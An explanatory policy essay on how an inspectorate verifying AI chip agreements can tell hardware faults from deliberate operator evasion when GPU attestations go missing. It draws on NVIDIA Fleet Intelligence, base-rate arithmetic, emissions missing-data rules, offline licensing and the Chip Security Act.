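# Telling hardware faults from deliberate evasion when AI chip attestations go missing

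## What chip attestation is and how it goes silent

Attestation lets a chip prove remotely what it is and what software it has started. Security hardware inside the chip signs a statement of these facts, and the recipient checks the signature. Cloud customers already use attestation to confirm that a rented machine is genuine and unmodified. Under proposed AI agreements and export rules, the processors that train and run AI models (mostly GPUs) would send such statements to an outside body, which could then keep track of the chips without stationing a person beside them.

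All of this depends on the statements arriving. Suppose the eight GPUs in one server have reported daily for months, and then stop. Three days later all eight report again, and every report passes verification. The company that runs them says a power supply failed. The outside body must then decide what it can conclude from the gap.

The verifier can conclude very little from the reports alone. It received no valid statement from the server's eight chips for three days. All eight stopped reporting together, so the cause is probably something they share, such as the server's power, its network link or a line in a configuration file. The verifier can't tell whether the chips were off, because a dead power supply and a pulled network cable would leave the same three-day gap.

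The operator is the company or state body that runs the chips and must account for them. The inspectorate is the body that receives attestations and judges compliance. A chip's attestation stream is the series of attestations it must send the inspectorate, either at set intervals or in response to challenges. A gap is a period in which expected attestations do not arrive or do not verify. A claimed failure is a gap that the operator attributes to a fault, whether or not the claim is true. The actual cause may be a hardware fault, which is an unintended failure of a chip, server, network link or power supply, or it may be evasion, in which the operator silences or alters attestations to hide where a chip is or what it computes.

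### One attestation, step by step

The inspectorate first sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip must include the nonce in its reply, so an operator cannot record a good report and replay it later.

The substance of the reply comes from the chip's last start-up. A chip loads its software in stages, each of which starts the next. In a measured boot the hardware computes a hash of every stage (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes) and folds it into a register. If M is the value in the register, c the code of the next stage and H the hash function, the update is

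M(new) = H( M(old) ‖ H(c) )

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot steer it back to a value of its choosing, so the final number depends on every stage and on their order. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the result as a tamper-evident record of what has loaded.

Next, the chip uses an attestation key to sign the measurements and the nonce together. The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip, and the chip uses that secret key to certify the attestation key. A chain of certificates links the attestation key to the manufacturer. Gloria Z points out that without this chain, a checker learns only that some key signed the hash.

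A verifier then checks the evidence. Intel (2026) documents a verification service that takes evidence from up to eight NVIDIA GPUs in one request and returns a list of results for each GPU. The results show whether the nonce matches, the signature verifies, the certificates are in date and unrevoked, and the driver and firmware match their reference values. These reference values, which NVIDIA calls Reference Integrity Manifests, come from its own firmware builds.

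A pass shows what software this particular chip started with, and that the chip could sign at some moment after the inspectorate sent the nonce. It does not show what the chip has computed since, or anything about the day before.

### What a timed reply adds

An attestation of this kind does not include the chip's location, but the inspectorate can estimate it roughly by timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives t seconds after the challenge was sent is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. That is 150 km for each millisecond of round trip. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, so 100 km is more realistic. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server that sent the challenge, and probably within 1,000 km. Without the signature, a closer machine could answer in the chip's place.

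An operator can delay a reply, which makes a chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make the reply travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that timing methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres for GPS. IAPS still favours timing, because an attacker can fake a GPS signal for as little as about $200 and satellite signals may not reach chips inside a data centre. But to do much better than the speed-of-light bound, the inspectorate has to make assumptions about ordinary network delays. An operator with private "dark" fibre, which avoids congestion and detours, can beat those delays and make a chip look closer than it is. Even so, IAPS thinks a software-only version would be good enough to catch a lot of smuggling, and estimates that it would cost under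 $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

Timing only bounds where the chip was when it answered, so it can't show where the chip was during a gap. A server that stops responding for three days and then replies from the right distance may have been moved and returned, or it may have stayed in its rack and kept working, which is more likely and harder to rule out. IAPS counts chips that used to report a location and have stopped among those behaving suspiciously, but that is little more than a reason to investigate.

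### What runs today

The nearest thing to a working attestation stream for AI chips is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, optional commercial software that customers install to monitor the health of their GPUs. NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025 and made it generally available under that name in May 2026. At the announcement, NVIDIA said its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. A small program on each server, the agent, reads power draw, temperature, utilisation, error codes and the state of the links between chips, and streams this data to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. The agent cannot change anything on the machine. Once a day, or on demand, it also collects signed evidence from the GPU for an integrity check, and NVIDIA's attestation service returns a pass or a fail.

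Fleet Intelligence attests only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* page confirms that it monitors the older Hopper chips without attestation, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes add the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations to the monitored list. At least for Hopper, the limit is in Fleet Intelligence rather than the chip, since Intel accepts attestations from H100s, which are Hopper chips, when they run in confidential-computing mode.

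The nonprofit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of restricted GPUs through Southeast Asian trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The GPUs were A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, none of which Fleet Intelligence attests.

That same article, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the first step away from voluntary use, in which NVIDIA made enrolment a condition of official partner status for cloud providers in Southeast Asia in November 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA announced a broader expansion of its export-control compliance programmes on 30 November. Some cloud providers outside the US that specialise in AI computing, often called neoclouds, must now use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have and where, for audits by the US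 Commerce Department. The article adds that NVIDIA will check customer sites after delivery and that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* describes the requirement as covering neoclouds outside the US, without limiting it to some of them.

NVIDIA's announcement gave neither a start date nor a method for checking location, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedure or penalty. Tom's Hardware describes software that estimates position from telemetry and network latency, which would be a kind of timing check. The product's inventory also has a site label, the "compute zone", but the operator passes this to the agent on enrolment,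 according to NVIDIA's *Inventory* page, so an inspectorate would learn from it only where the operator says the machine is.

This is a company's scheme for export control. NVIDIA makes, sells and verifies the chips, and one government audits the outcome. No such system yet operates under an international agreement, and nobody has built an inspectorate for one.

### Where a report can get lost

NVIDIA's published manuals and bug fixes for Fleet Intelligence describe many ways that attestations can stop without deliberate evasion.

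A GPU can hang or drop off the internal bus that connects it to its server (the NVIDIA release notes list "Off the Bus" as a fault category). It then stops signing attestations, though the other seven GPUs in the server may continue. If the server itself loses power or crashes, all eight stop at once.

A healthy GPU in a healthy server can still stop reporting because of the software that carries its monitoring data. NVIDIA's *Architecture* page shows that the data passes from the GPU through the driver, a management library and a monitoring service to the agent, which sends it out. According to the release notes, version 1.2 fixed a bug in which a hung driver made the agent's exports fail. Version 1.4 fixed another, in which one GPU that the management library could not detect kept the agent from sending the initial machine data for the whole server, so a single faulty chip could make the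 server's other GPUs look missing. Version 1.3 addressed duplicate serial numbers on GB200 GPUs, which an inspector could have mistaken for cloned identities.

Attestations can also go missing because of credential or network problems. An operator needs a token to enrol a machine, and NVIDIA's *Usage* guide says enrolment can fail because the token has expired or been revoked, or because the service is limiting requests or is briefly down. Unenrolling a machine stops its exports altogether, and the guide suggests doing this when retiring a machine or investigating an authentication problem. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* guide covers network problems, which commonly involve name lookup, firewall rules or blocked web traffic.

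An attestation can also go missing because the checking service failed, through no fault of the operator. Intel forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and issues no result if that service is down. If the service is slow, the nonce may expire before the check finishes. Intel recommends that customers build in retries. It also offers a local verifier, but that verifier still fetches its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. An outage at NVIDIA would presumably affect many operators at once, which would make it easy to recognise.

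Finally, attestation could fail because of timing. In the sample result that Intel publishes, the GPU's certificate runs until the year 9999, but the certificates on the reference values for its firmware and driver expire in October and December 2027. A chip that nobody has touched could start failing when those certificates expire. A chip could also fail if its operator installs a new driver before the inspectorate has reference values for it.

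An operator can deliberately imitate most of these faults, some of them with one line of text. NVIDIA's *Configuration* page lists a setting that switches attestation off. The operator also chooses the interval between attestations, which is 24 hours by default and can be as short as five minutes. At the default, a chip can be out of contact for most of a day without missing an attestation. The health data, which are sent every minute, would show the gap, but the operator can lengthen that interval to 24 hours as well.

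With those defaults, the server in the opening example would miss three attestations per chip and 4,320 health reports over three days. If the network had failed but the server had kept running, the server would still have its own readings, but only from the last 24 hours. Each export covers only the latest minute and is retried three times if it fails. By the time the connection returned, readings from the first two days would be missing from both the server and the central service. The central service keeps the data that reaches it for 365 days, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. A scheme built for inspection would need to store readings locally for much longer, which would be an inexpensive change.

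The operator could also have fabricated the readings offered as evidence of a failure. NVIDIA describes device signatures for the integrity evidence, but not for temperatures and error codes, which come from an agent running on the operator's own server. The agent includes a fault-injection option for testing, which is off by default. An error in the log therefore gives the operator's account some support but doesn't prove it.

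An inspectorate should still be slow to accuse an operator of evasion. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains the main standards in this area, warns in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that some machines in any large deployment will fail, and that one bad attestation signal can cause hardware worth millions to be wrongly condemned. The group wants nearly all attestation failures to reflect real problems rather than bugs, but it concedes that this would require every device, bus and interconnect to behave perfectly.

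### Four things an inspectorate can observe

Whatever the cause, it reaches the inspectorate in one of four forms, and they differ a lot in how much they reveal.

1. No report. This fits nearly every cause above, innocent or not. What helps is anything else that still arrives. Fleet Intelligence has a separate heartbeat from the agent and shows when each machine was last seen. If the heartbeat continues while the attestations stop, the server has power and a network connection, and an operator who blames a dead power supply has some explaining to do.

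2. A late report. A reply to Monday's nonce turns up on Wednesday. The chip signed it at some point between the two, and that is all the inspectorate can establish. The distance bound is worthless, since light goes a long way in two days. A strict service will have let the nonce expire, in which case the late report shows up as a failed one.

3. A report that fails verification. This is the most informative of the four, provided that the inspectorate sees which check failed. An expired certificate points to the calendar. A nonce that does not match could mean a replayed report, or only a muddled retry. Firmware that matches no reference value might be a new release or might be tampering, and deserves attention first. Intel's format keeps the separate results for each chip next to the overall verdict. An inspectorate that received only pass or fail, which is what NVIDIA's attestation service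 hands to Fleet Intelligence, would lose the useful part.

4. A valid report that shows a reset. Everything checks out, but the chip has restarted since its previous report. Repairs look like this. So does an operator who boots unapproved software for three days and then boots the approved version again, because the measurements describe only the latest start-up. Whether a report reveals the restart at all depends on the chip's counters and clocks; Intel's sample result includes firmware versions and secure-boot status but no count of restarts.

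The eight GPUs in the example sent no reports for three days and then sent valid ones, which would show a reset if the hardware records resets. A failed power supply that a technician replaced on the third day could produce this pattern, and so could three days of undeclared work with the network cable unplugged and a reboot at the end.

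## The case for presuming a hardware fault

Servers break often, so the simplest rule for an inspectorate is to assume a hardware fault when a server sends no attestations for three days. Under that rule, the inspectorate logs the gap as a fault and takes no action against the operator unless it has other evidence of evasion.

Nobody appears to have argued in print for applying this rule to attestation gaps, so the argument below is a reconstruction. Its arithmetic comes from computer security, where analysts have long had to pick a few real intrusions out of many alarms. Its account of the harms comes mostly from work on verifying AI agreements.

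The rule covers missing reports and does not excuse every failed check. If a chip returns a signed report that shows unapproved firmware, the inspectorate has positive evidence and needs no presumption. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) describes an experiment with attestation between vehicles and roadside equipment, in which the verifier detected a change to a protected file and identified the event that had failed. A bare "fail" is little more useful than a missing report, because it could also mean that the evidence was merely old.

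### The base-rate argument

Suppose that evasion accounts for 1 gap in 1,000. This is the prior, the probability of evasion before the inspectorate looks at anything besides the gap. A gap does make evasion more likely, since an operator whose servers never go silent can't be evading in this way, but it only raises the probability to 1 in 1,000.

Now give the inspectorate an indicator, meaning some sign that turns up more often after evasion than after a fault. A heartbeat that carried on while the attestations stopped might serve. Suppose the indicator fires on 90% of evasions and on 2% of faults, which sounds like a good test. With E for evasion and F for a fault, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged gap is evasion:

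P(E | flag) = P(flag | E) · P(E) / [ P(flag | E) · P(E) + P(flag | F) · P(F) ]

= 0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.043

So about 96 of every 100 flagged gaps are faults. For example, an inspectorate might see 13,500 gaps a year, a figure that follows from the failure rates under "How often GPU clusters fail, and which failures stop the reports". Evasion causes 13 or 14 of them, and the indicator flags about 12 of those. Faults cause the rest, and the indicator wrongly flags 2% of those, or about 270. The inspectorate would have to investigate 23 flagged gaps for each evasion it found.

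Most people guess much higher than 4% because they consider how good the test is but forget how rare the thing it tests for is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines its effect on software that detects computer break-ins. In the paper's example, a small site logs a million audit records a day, about 20 of which come from real intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it could wrongly flag no more than 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

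Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detection system far more than the detection rate does. The same is true for attestation gaps, where an indicator that detected every evasion instead of 90% would raise the probability that a flagged gap is an evasion only from 4.3% to 4.8%. An inspectorate starts from a better position than Axelsson's site, where 1 record in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion, because it has to judge only the gaps and not the routine reports.

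The prior probability of evasion and the false-alarm rate do matter. The table gives the probability that a flagged gap is evasion, for an indicator that still flags 90% of evasions.

| Share of gaps that are evasion | Fires on 2% of faults | Fires on 0.2% of faults | Fires on 0.02% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 31% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 82% | 98% |
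| 1 in 10 | 83% | 98% | over 99% |

A tenfold rise in the prior increases the odds that a flagged gap is evasion about as much as a tenfold cut in false alarms. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds of evasion after the flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under evasion than under a fault. Here that ratio is 0.9 / 0.02, or 45, so odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 22. For a flagged gap to be more likely evasion than not, either the prior has to exceed about 1 in 46, or the indicator has to fire on fewer than about 1 fault in 1,100.

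A second indicator, just as good and independent of the first, would raise the 4% to 67% if both fired. But independence is hard to achieve. If an unusual kind of power failure sets off both indicators, the second adds very little.

None of these inputs was measured. Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective, and there is even less evidence for attestation gaps because no inspectorate exists to count them. The arithmetic still shows that an indicator can look excellent and be wrong about nearly every operator it flags. It cannot show that evasion is rare, which the presumption of a hardware fault has to assume.

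### What a false accusation costs

How much 270 false alarms a year matter depends on what the inspectorate does after each one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a series of escalating responses to ambiguous evidence, which gives some idea of the burden. The first response, a request for clarification, takes little time or money, but a focused investigation takes a lot of both. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes the nearest nuclear equivalent, in which inspectors re-establish a facility's whole inventory, as time-consuming and costly.

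These costs could decide whether an agreement survives. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two rival powers, each of which will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the pause. In the paper's worked example, voluntary cooperation remains possible for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules cooperation out from the start. The payoffs are assumptions, so the months mean little by themselves. But an inspectorate that spends most of its budget visiting servers with real hardware faults pays more for the same deterrence, and in this model the two powers can't pay much more before cooperation fails.

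As its checks escalate, the inspectorate starts to see things the operator has good reason to hide. It might ask for more detailed test results, or send people to read the operator's code, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts would breach confidentiality. An AI company's model weights and algorithms are most of what it owns, and its government may regard them as state secrets. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a state's security. Gan's model leaves out this security risk, so it probably understates the harm a false alarm does. A rival that wanted to see this information would also have a reason to argue for a sensitive alarm.

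The most severe responses are pauses and penalties. An inspectorate could demand that the operator switch off whole clusters while it investigates, at a high economic cost. If it then formally found evasion, other states would have to respond. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that states would verify through security hardware in their AI chips, but that the chips would not enforce. States that failed to comply or to provide verification would face retaliation, which would probably include the others ceasing to verify and comply. On that wording, a long enough gap in attestations could bring retaliation by itself. In Gan's model, too, a government that finds cheating early enough restarts development, so a mistaken finding could end a pause that nobody had broken.

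Too many alarms also wear out the people who answer them. Agencies that monitor offenders with ankle tags have the same problem. Axelsson thought that when only about 2% of alarms were real, nobody would bother to respond, even if the staff had time to check them all. This was an untested opinion, but the 4% in the example above is hardly more encouraging. Axelsson also repeated some old security lore that the best time to get past an alarm system is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms. An evader could similarly wait for a week with many real failures.

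States have lived with frequent false alarms in a much more dangerous setting. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), US early-warning systems raised 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, and staff had to assess each one before they could rule it out. The 270 a year in the example is about five a week. This precedent only partly supports presuming a hardware fault. It shows that false alarms create a lot of work, but also that a state can cope with them if someone checks before anybody acts.

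### What the chip industry has objected to

Industry critics have raised a related complaint about the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling. The bill would require chipmakers to track where advanced AI processors are and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had yet to pass.

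Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warned that legitimate firms would have to spend time and money on "reporting false positives" while sophisticated smugglers carried on. He was writing about location tracking and did not estimate how many false positives to expect, but his worry applies at least as well to chips that stop sending attestations. A chipmaker that had to report suspicions and feared blame for any diversion it missed would be tempted to report every chip that dropped out of contact.

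The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade body for US chipmakers, raised a different objection in March 2026, saying it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). That objection concerns whether the technology works. The base-rate argument would hold even if it worked perfectly, because somebody would still have to decide which of 13,500 missing attestations mattered.

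The SIA's objection has also lost some force since then. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but the news site Infobae notes that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA has not confirmed it. The spread of Fleet Intelligence is also fair evidence that monitoring is feasible at scale. It does not settle Hoefer's point, because we can't tell from a count of enrolled GPUs how many go silent in an ordinary week, or how many of those silences would look suspicious.

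### What an evader would do with the presumption

Announcing this presumption would help evaders. Operators would know that the inspectorate treats missing attestations as hardware faults, so anyone who deliberately withheld them could claim a fault.

The presumption of a hardware fault depends on evasion being rare, but it also removes one of the things that keep evasion rare. Suppose an operator gains G from an evasion and loses L if the inspectorate penalises it, which happens with probability p. The threat of a penalty deters the operator only if pL is greater than G. If the inspectorate never acts on a gap alone, p is zero for anyone who leaves no other trace, and no penalty is large enough to deter them. More operators would then evade, and evasion would cause a larger share of gaps. If that share reached 1 in 10, the same indicator that was wrong 96% of the time would be right 83%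 of the time.

We don't know how far the prior would rise, but it probably shouldn't be set very low. In Gan's game, each country still has an incentive to advance secretly during a pause, and monitoring deters it from doing so. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for states that spend billions of dollars on subverting verification. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) summarises a US indictment alleging that about $510 million worth of servers went to China within a few weeks in 2025, and that the accused used replica servers to fool inspectors. These allegations concern export controls rather than a treaty, but anyone willing to build replica servers would presumably also be willing to unplug a cable to stop attestations.

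On the original numbers, presuming a hardware fault would be correct for 99.9% of gaps, even though it would miss all 13 or 14 evasions.

Defenders of this presumption can reasonably reply that penalties can be based on a pattern of gaps rather than any single gap. One gap rarely hides much computing. Eight GPUs working for three days provide 24 GPU-days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reserves the term "large-scale" for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips for 60 days comes to 120,000 GPU-days, or 5,000 gaps of that size. An operator that reported thousands of extra power-supply failures would stand out, although one that claimed a single long outage across a whole building would need far fewer false reports.

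An inspectorate could therefore keep a running count of gaps without accusing anyone over a single one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a party from assembling a serious violation out of many ambiguous ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes a similar compromise, using "waiting-time policies" to decide how to respond.

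Waiting is also risky. The inspectorate can't interpret a pattern of gaps until it knows how many an honest operator would have, and a pattern takes time to build up. In Gan's example, the time that the country behind needs to catch a paused leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years, because both sides' computing power keeps growing. If a cheat worked at full speed, as in that example, an inspectorate that then needed six months of gaps to be sure of a pattern would be too late. A programme hidden in power failures would be slower, which would give the inspectorate more time, but how much more depends on how much computing the gaps can hide.

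## The case for making the operator answer for silence

An inspectorate that presumes a hardware fault asks nothing of the operator, who probably knows why the server stopped reporting. The opposite approach makes the operator bear the consequences of a gap unless it can show what happened. An agreement could do this by counting the missing hours as hours of use, by having chips stop working when they lose contact, or by giving the operator a deadline to report the fault and repair it.

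An inspectorate could apply any of these rules without accusing the operator of evasion, so the base-rate argument doesn't defeat them. Suppose again that 1 gap in 1,000 is evasion. A three-day gap at an eight-GPU server then hides 0.024 GPU-days of work on average, out of the 24 that the server could have done. Counting all 24 against the operator would overestimate the hidden work a thousandfold, but the rule is meant to make operators keep their attestations coming. Similarly, a company that loses its receipts may have to pay tax on money it really did spend, without anyone accusing it of fraud.

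### Why the burden should fall on the operator

The operator controls the building, the cables and the configuration files, and it has the evidence of a fault, such as the repair ticket, the dead power supply and the invoice for the new one. The operator can produce these easily, whereas the inspectorate would have to send someone to look. If every operator knew that unexplained gaps would be penalized, honest operators would keep such records, and an operator that had none would look more suspicious than it does today.

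The operator is also the only party that can make gaps rarer. It can buy a second network connection, batteries and spare parts. If the inspectorate presumes that gaps are hardware faults, an operator gets no credit for buying these, and one that wants to evade is better off without them, because poor reliability gives it an excuse.

The last section described an operator that gains G from an evasion and loses L with probability p. If every gap also costs the operator C, evasion pays only when

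G > C + pL

The charge C deters some evasion even when p is zero, so the inspectorate can use it without being able to tell evasion from a fault. The drawback is that honest operators also pay C every time something breaks.

Another weakness of putting the burden of proof on the operator is that the operator can fake the proof, including repair tickets and error logs. The inspectorate should therefore give more weight to evidence that is harder to fake, such as the electricity company's record of a power cut, or a failed part whose serial number the manufacturer can check. Even a genuine broken part doesn't show that the server was idle for three days, because the operator could have saved the part from an earlier failure to use as an excuse.

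### Counting missing hours as use

US power plants already work under a rule of this kind. They measure the sulphur dioxide in their exhaust continuously, and under the federal trading programme they must hold an allowance for every ton they emit. When a monitor fails, Part 75 of the Environmental Protection Agency's regulations specifies the number to enter for the missing hours. eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* bases that number on the length of the gap and the monitor's record.

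If the monitor has supplied good data at least 95% of the time, the plant fills a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hour before and the hour after. For a longer gap, it must use the 90th percentile of its last 720 hours of good data (a level it exceeded in only a tenth of those hours), or the before-and-after average if that is higher. If the monitor has supplied good data between 90% and 95% of the time, the plant can use the simple average only for gaps of up to 8 hours, and the percentile for longer gaps rises to the 95th. Between 80% and 90%, the plant must enter the highest reading from the 720 hours, however short the gap. Below 80%, it must enter the maximum potential concentration, a worst-case value that doesn't depend on its recent readings.

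The same schedule could apply to a server that goes silent for 72 hours, with GPU utilisation in place of sulphur dioxide. Eight GPUs could do at most 576 GPU-hours of work in that time. Suppose that they ran at 60% in the hours on either side of the gap, that their 90th and 95th percentiles over the previous 720 hours were 80% and 90%, and that their busiest hour reached 95%. These figures are invented. If every gap lasts three days and the inspectorate measures availability over a year, the charge for the latest gap rises like this:

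| Three-day gaps in the past year | Share of hours with reports | Utilisation assumed | GPU-hours charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 95% or more | 80% | 461 |
| 7 to 12 | 90% to 95% | 90% | 518 |
| 13 to 24 | 80% to 90% | 95% | 547 |
| 25 or more | below 80% | 100% | 576 |

The use counted for a missing hour rises by only a quarter from the top step to the bottom, because a busy AI server normally runs close to its maximum load. The steps matter more to a power plant that removes most of the sulphur from its smoke, since its worst-case emissions may be many times their usual level. For chips, an agreement might as well skip the percentiles and count every missing hour as full use.

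Copying the lenient treatment of short gaps would be a mistake. An operator could leave a server idle for an hour, disconnect it from the network, run its GPUs at full load for 24 hours, then reconnect it and leave it idle for another hour. Average use in the hours before and after the gap would be close to zero. The operator could do this 18 times a year before availability fell below 95%.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that a chimney monitor and a furnace are separate machines, while a GPU both does the computing and signs the attestations. When the monitor breaks, the furnace probably keeps burning, and Part 75 counts only the hours in which the plant was operating. Whatever stops a GPU's attestations often stops its computing too. If attestations go missing because a network cable failed, it is reasonable to assume the GPU was in full use, but that assumption is badly wrong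 if the power supply failed.

A fair version would let the operator prove that the server was off. Similarly, under Part 75, a plant that can show its pollution-control equipment kept working through the gap may enter a lower number based on its controlled emissions. For a server, the proof might come from a sealed electricity meter on the rack, which the inspectorate could read. If the meter showed almost no power use for 72 hours, the charge would be almost nothing.

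According to the eCFR, plants can also avoid substitution by using a certified backup monitor. One GPU can't attest for another, so the closest equivalent a data centre can buy is a second route for the reports, which helps with network faults but not with dead chips.

Substituting full use for missing attestations also requires a rule that limits an amount of computing. If an agreement caps each operator's total computing, the inspectorate can deduct 576 GPU-hours from the quota, and the operator gains no extra computing by hiding its use. If the agreement bans a certain kind of training run, the inspectorate still won't know after the deduction whether the chips took part in one. Export rules mostly limit where a chip may be and who may use it, so assuming full use would be very little help in enforcing them.

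### Chips that stop without a new licence

An agreement could instead build the consequence into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which each licence is a cryptographic key that lets the chip do a set amount of work, such as a number of operations. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another licence.

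Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Bill Foster was planning something similar, a bill to track exported chips and keep any without a proper export licence from starting up.

The inspectorate no longer has to work out why a gap occurred before it can limit the damage. A chip that loses contact can do only the work left on its licence, and a dead chip does none. If each licence covers seven days at full speed, an operator that disconnects the example server just after renewal can still hide all 24 GPU-days of work in the three-day gap. With one-day licences, it can hide only 8 GPU-days before the GPUs stop.

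Developers might not need new hardware for this. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argues that a firmware update could add offline licensing to chips with common security features within a year. The paper concedes that this would not be fully secure, though it could make workarounds unreliable or very expensive. A state that invests heavily in cheating might still pay for them.

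Short licences limit hidden work, but they also make network faults more costly. Large training runs divide one job among many servers, and if one server stops, the rest usually have to wait. Suppose a run uses 2,000 servers for 60 days, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of missing a renewal, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stops during the run is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(2,000 × 60) ≈ 70%

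Developers save their progress regularly, so a single missed renewal need not mean losing the whole run. They would lose the work since the last save, plus the time it takes to fix or replace the server. An outage at the licensing body would be much worse, because it could stop every operator's run on the same day.

Supporters of licensing suggest several ways to limit the harm from network faults. Chips could renew their licences early, so that they always have a few days' work in reserve. An expired licence could slow the chip instead of stopping it. Since a licence is only a key, an operator with a broken connection could perhaps carry it in by hand. But a three-day reserve would also let an evader work for three days out of the inspectorate's sight.

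The larger obstacle is political. *Near-Term Enforcement* counts it as an advantage that regulators could revoke access to chips in an emergency. A rival state would hardly agree, and neither would a company that had spent billions on a data centre.

### A deadline to report and repair

The mildest rule does not penalize the gap itself. The operator might have a day to report that a server has gone silent and a week to restore its attestations or hand the hardware over for inspection. Rules for tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, also set repair deadlines. The operator of the example server would comply, since the server came back on the third day.

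An evader who reported a false power failure and "repaired" it on the third day would also meet the deadline. A deadline limits the length of each gap but not the number of gaps. It does put the operator's explanation on record, though. If an inspectorate later finds that the supposedly dead server was drawing power, it can punish the false statement without proving what the server was computing.

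The Chip Security Act comes closest to putting such a duty into US law, although it concerns where chips are and not what they compute. Its fullest recent wording is in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June as an addition to the House defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require that exported AI chips carry or come with a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits would count, as would signals that a trusted server uses to check a chip's location. The department could also accept "attestations", which here means a company's statements that all its chips are accounted for, rather than signatures from a chip. The company would have to be US-headquartered or otherwise reliable.

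The final rule "may include" a duty to tell Commerce whenever the mechanisms "fail to confirm" that a chip has not been diverted. That wording puts the burden on whoever has to report, because the mechanisms can't confirm this for a chip that stops responding. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier text that required exporters to notify the government only if they obtained "credible information" of diversion or tampering, so silence alone would probably not have triggered a report.

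Much would still depend on Commerce. The June text allows an unspecified "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. A three-day gap might well fall within it, and if Commerce accepted periodic audits as the mechanism, nobody would notice the gap. The text also leaves Commerce to clarify who must report. If the duty falls on chipmakers, the case for it is somewhat weaker, because a chipmaker doesn't control the data centre or hold the repair records. It would have to pass the duty on by contract, much as NVIDIA now does with Fleet Intelligence.

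The bill does not require chips to stop by default. Under the June text, nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area), or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates the clause, which says only that the Act does not direct Commerce to require them and leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. The bill also exempts chips inside the United States, so an international agreement could not rely on it for American data centres.

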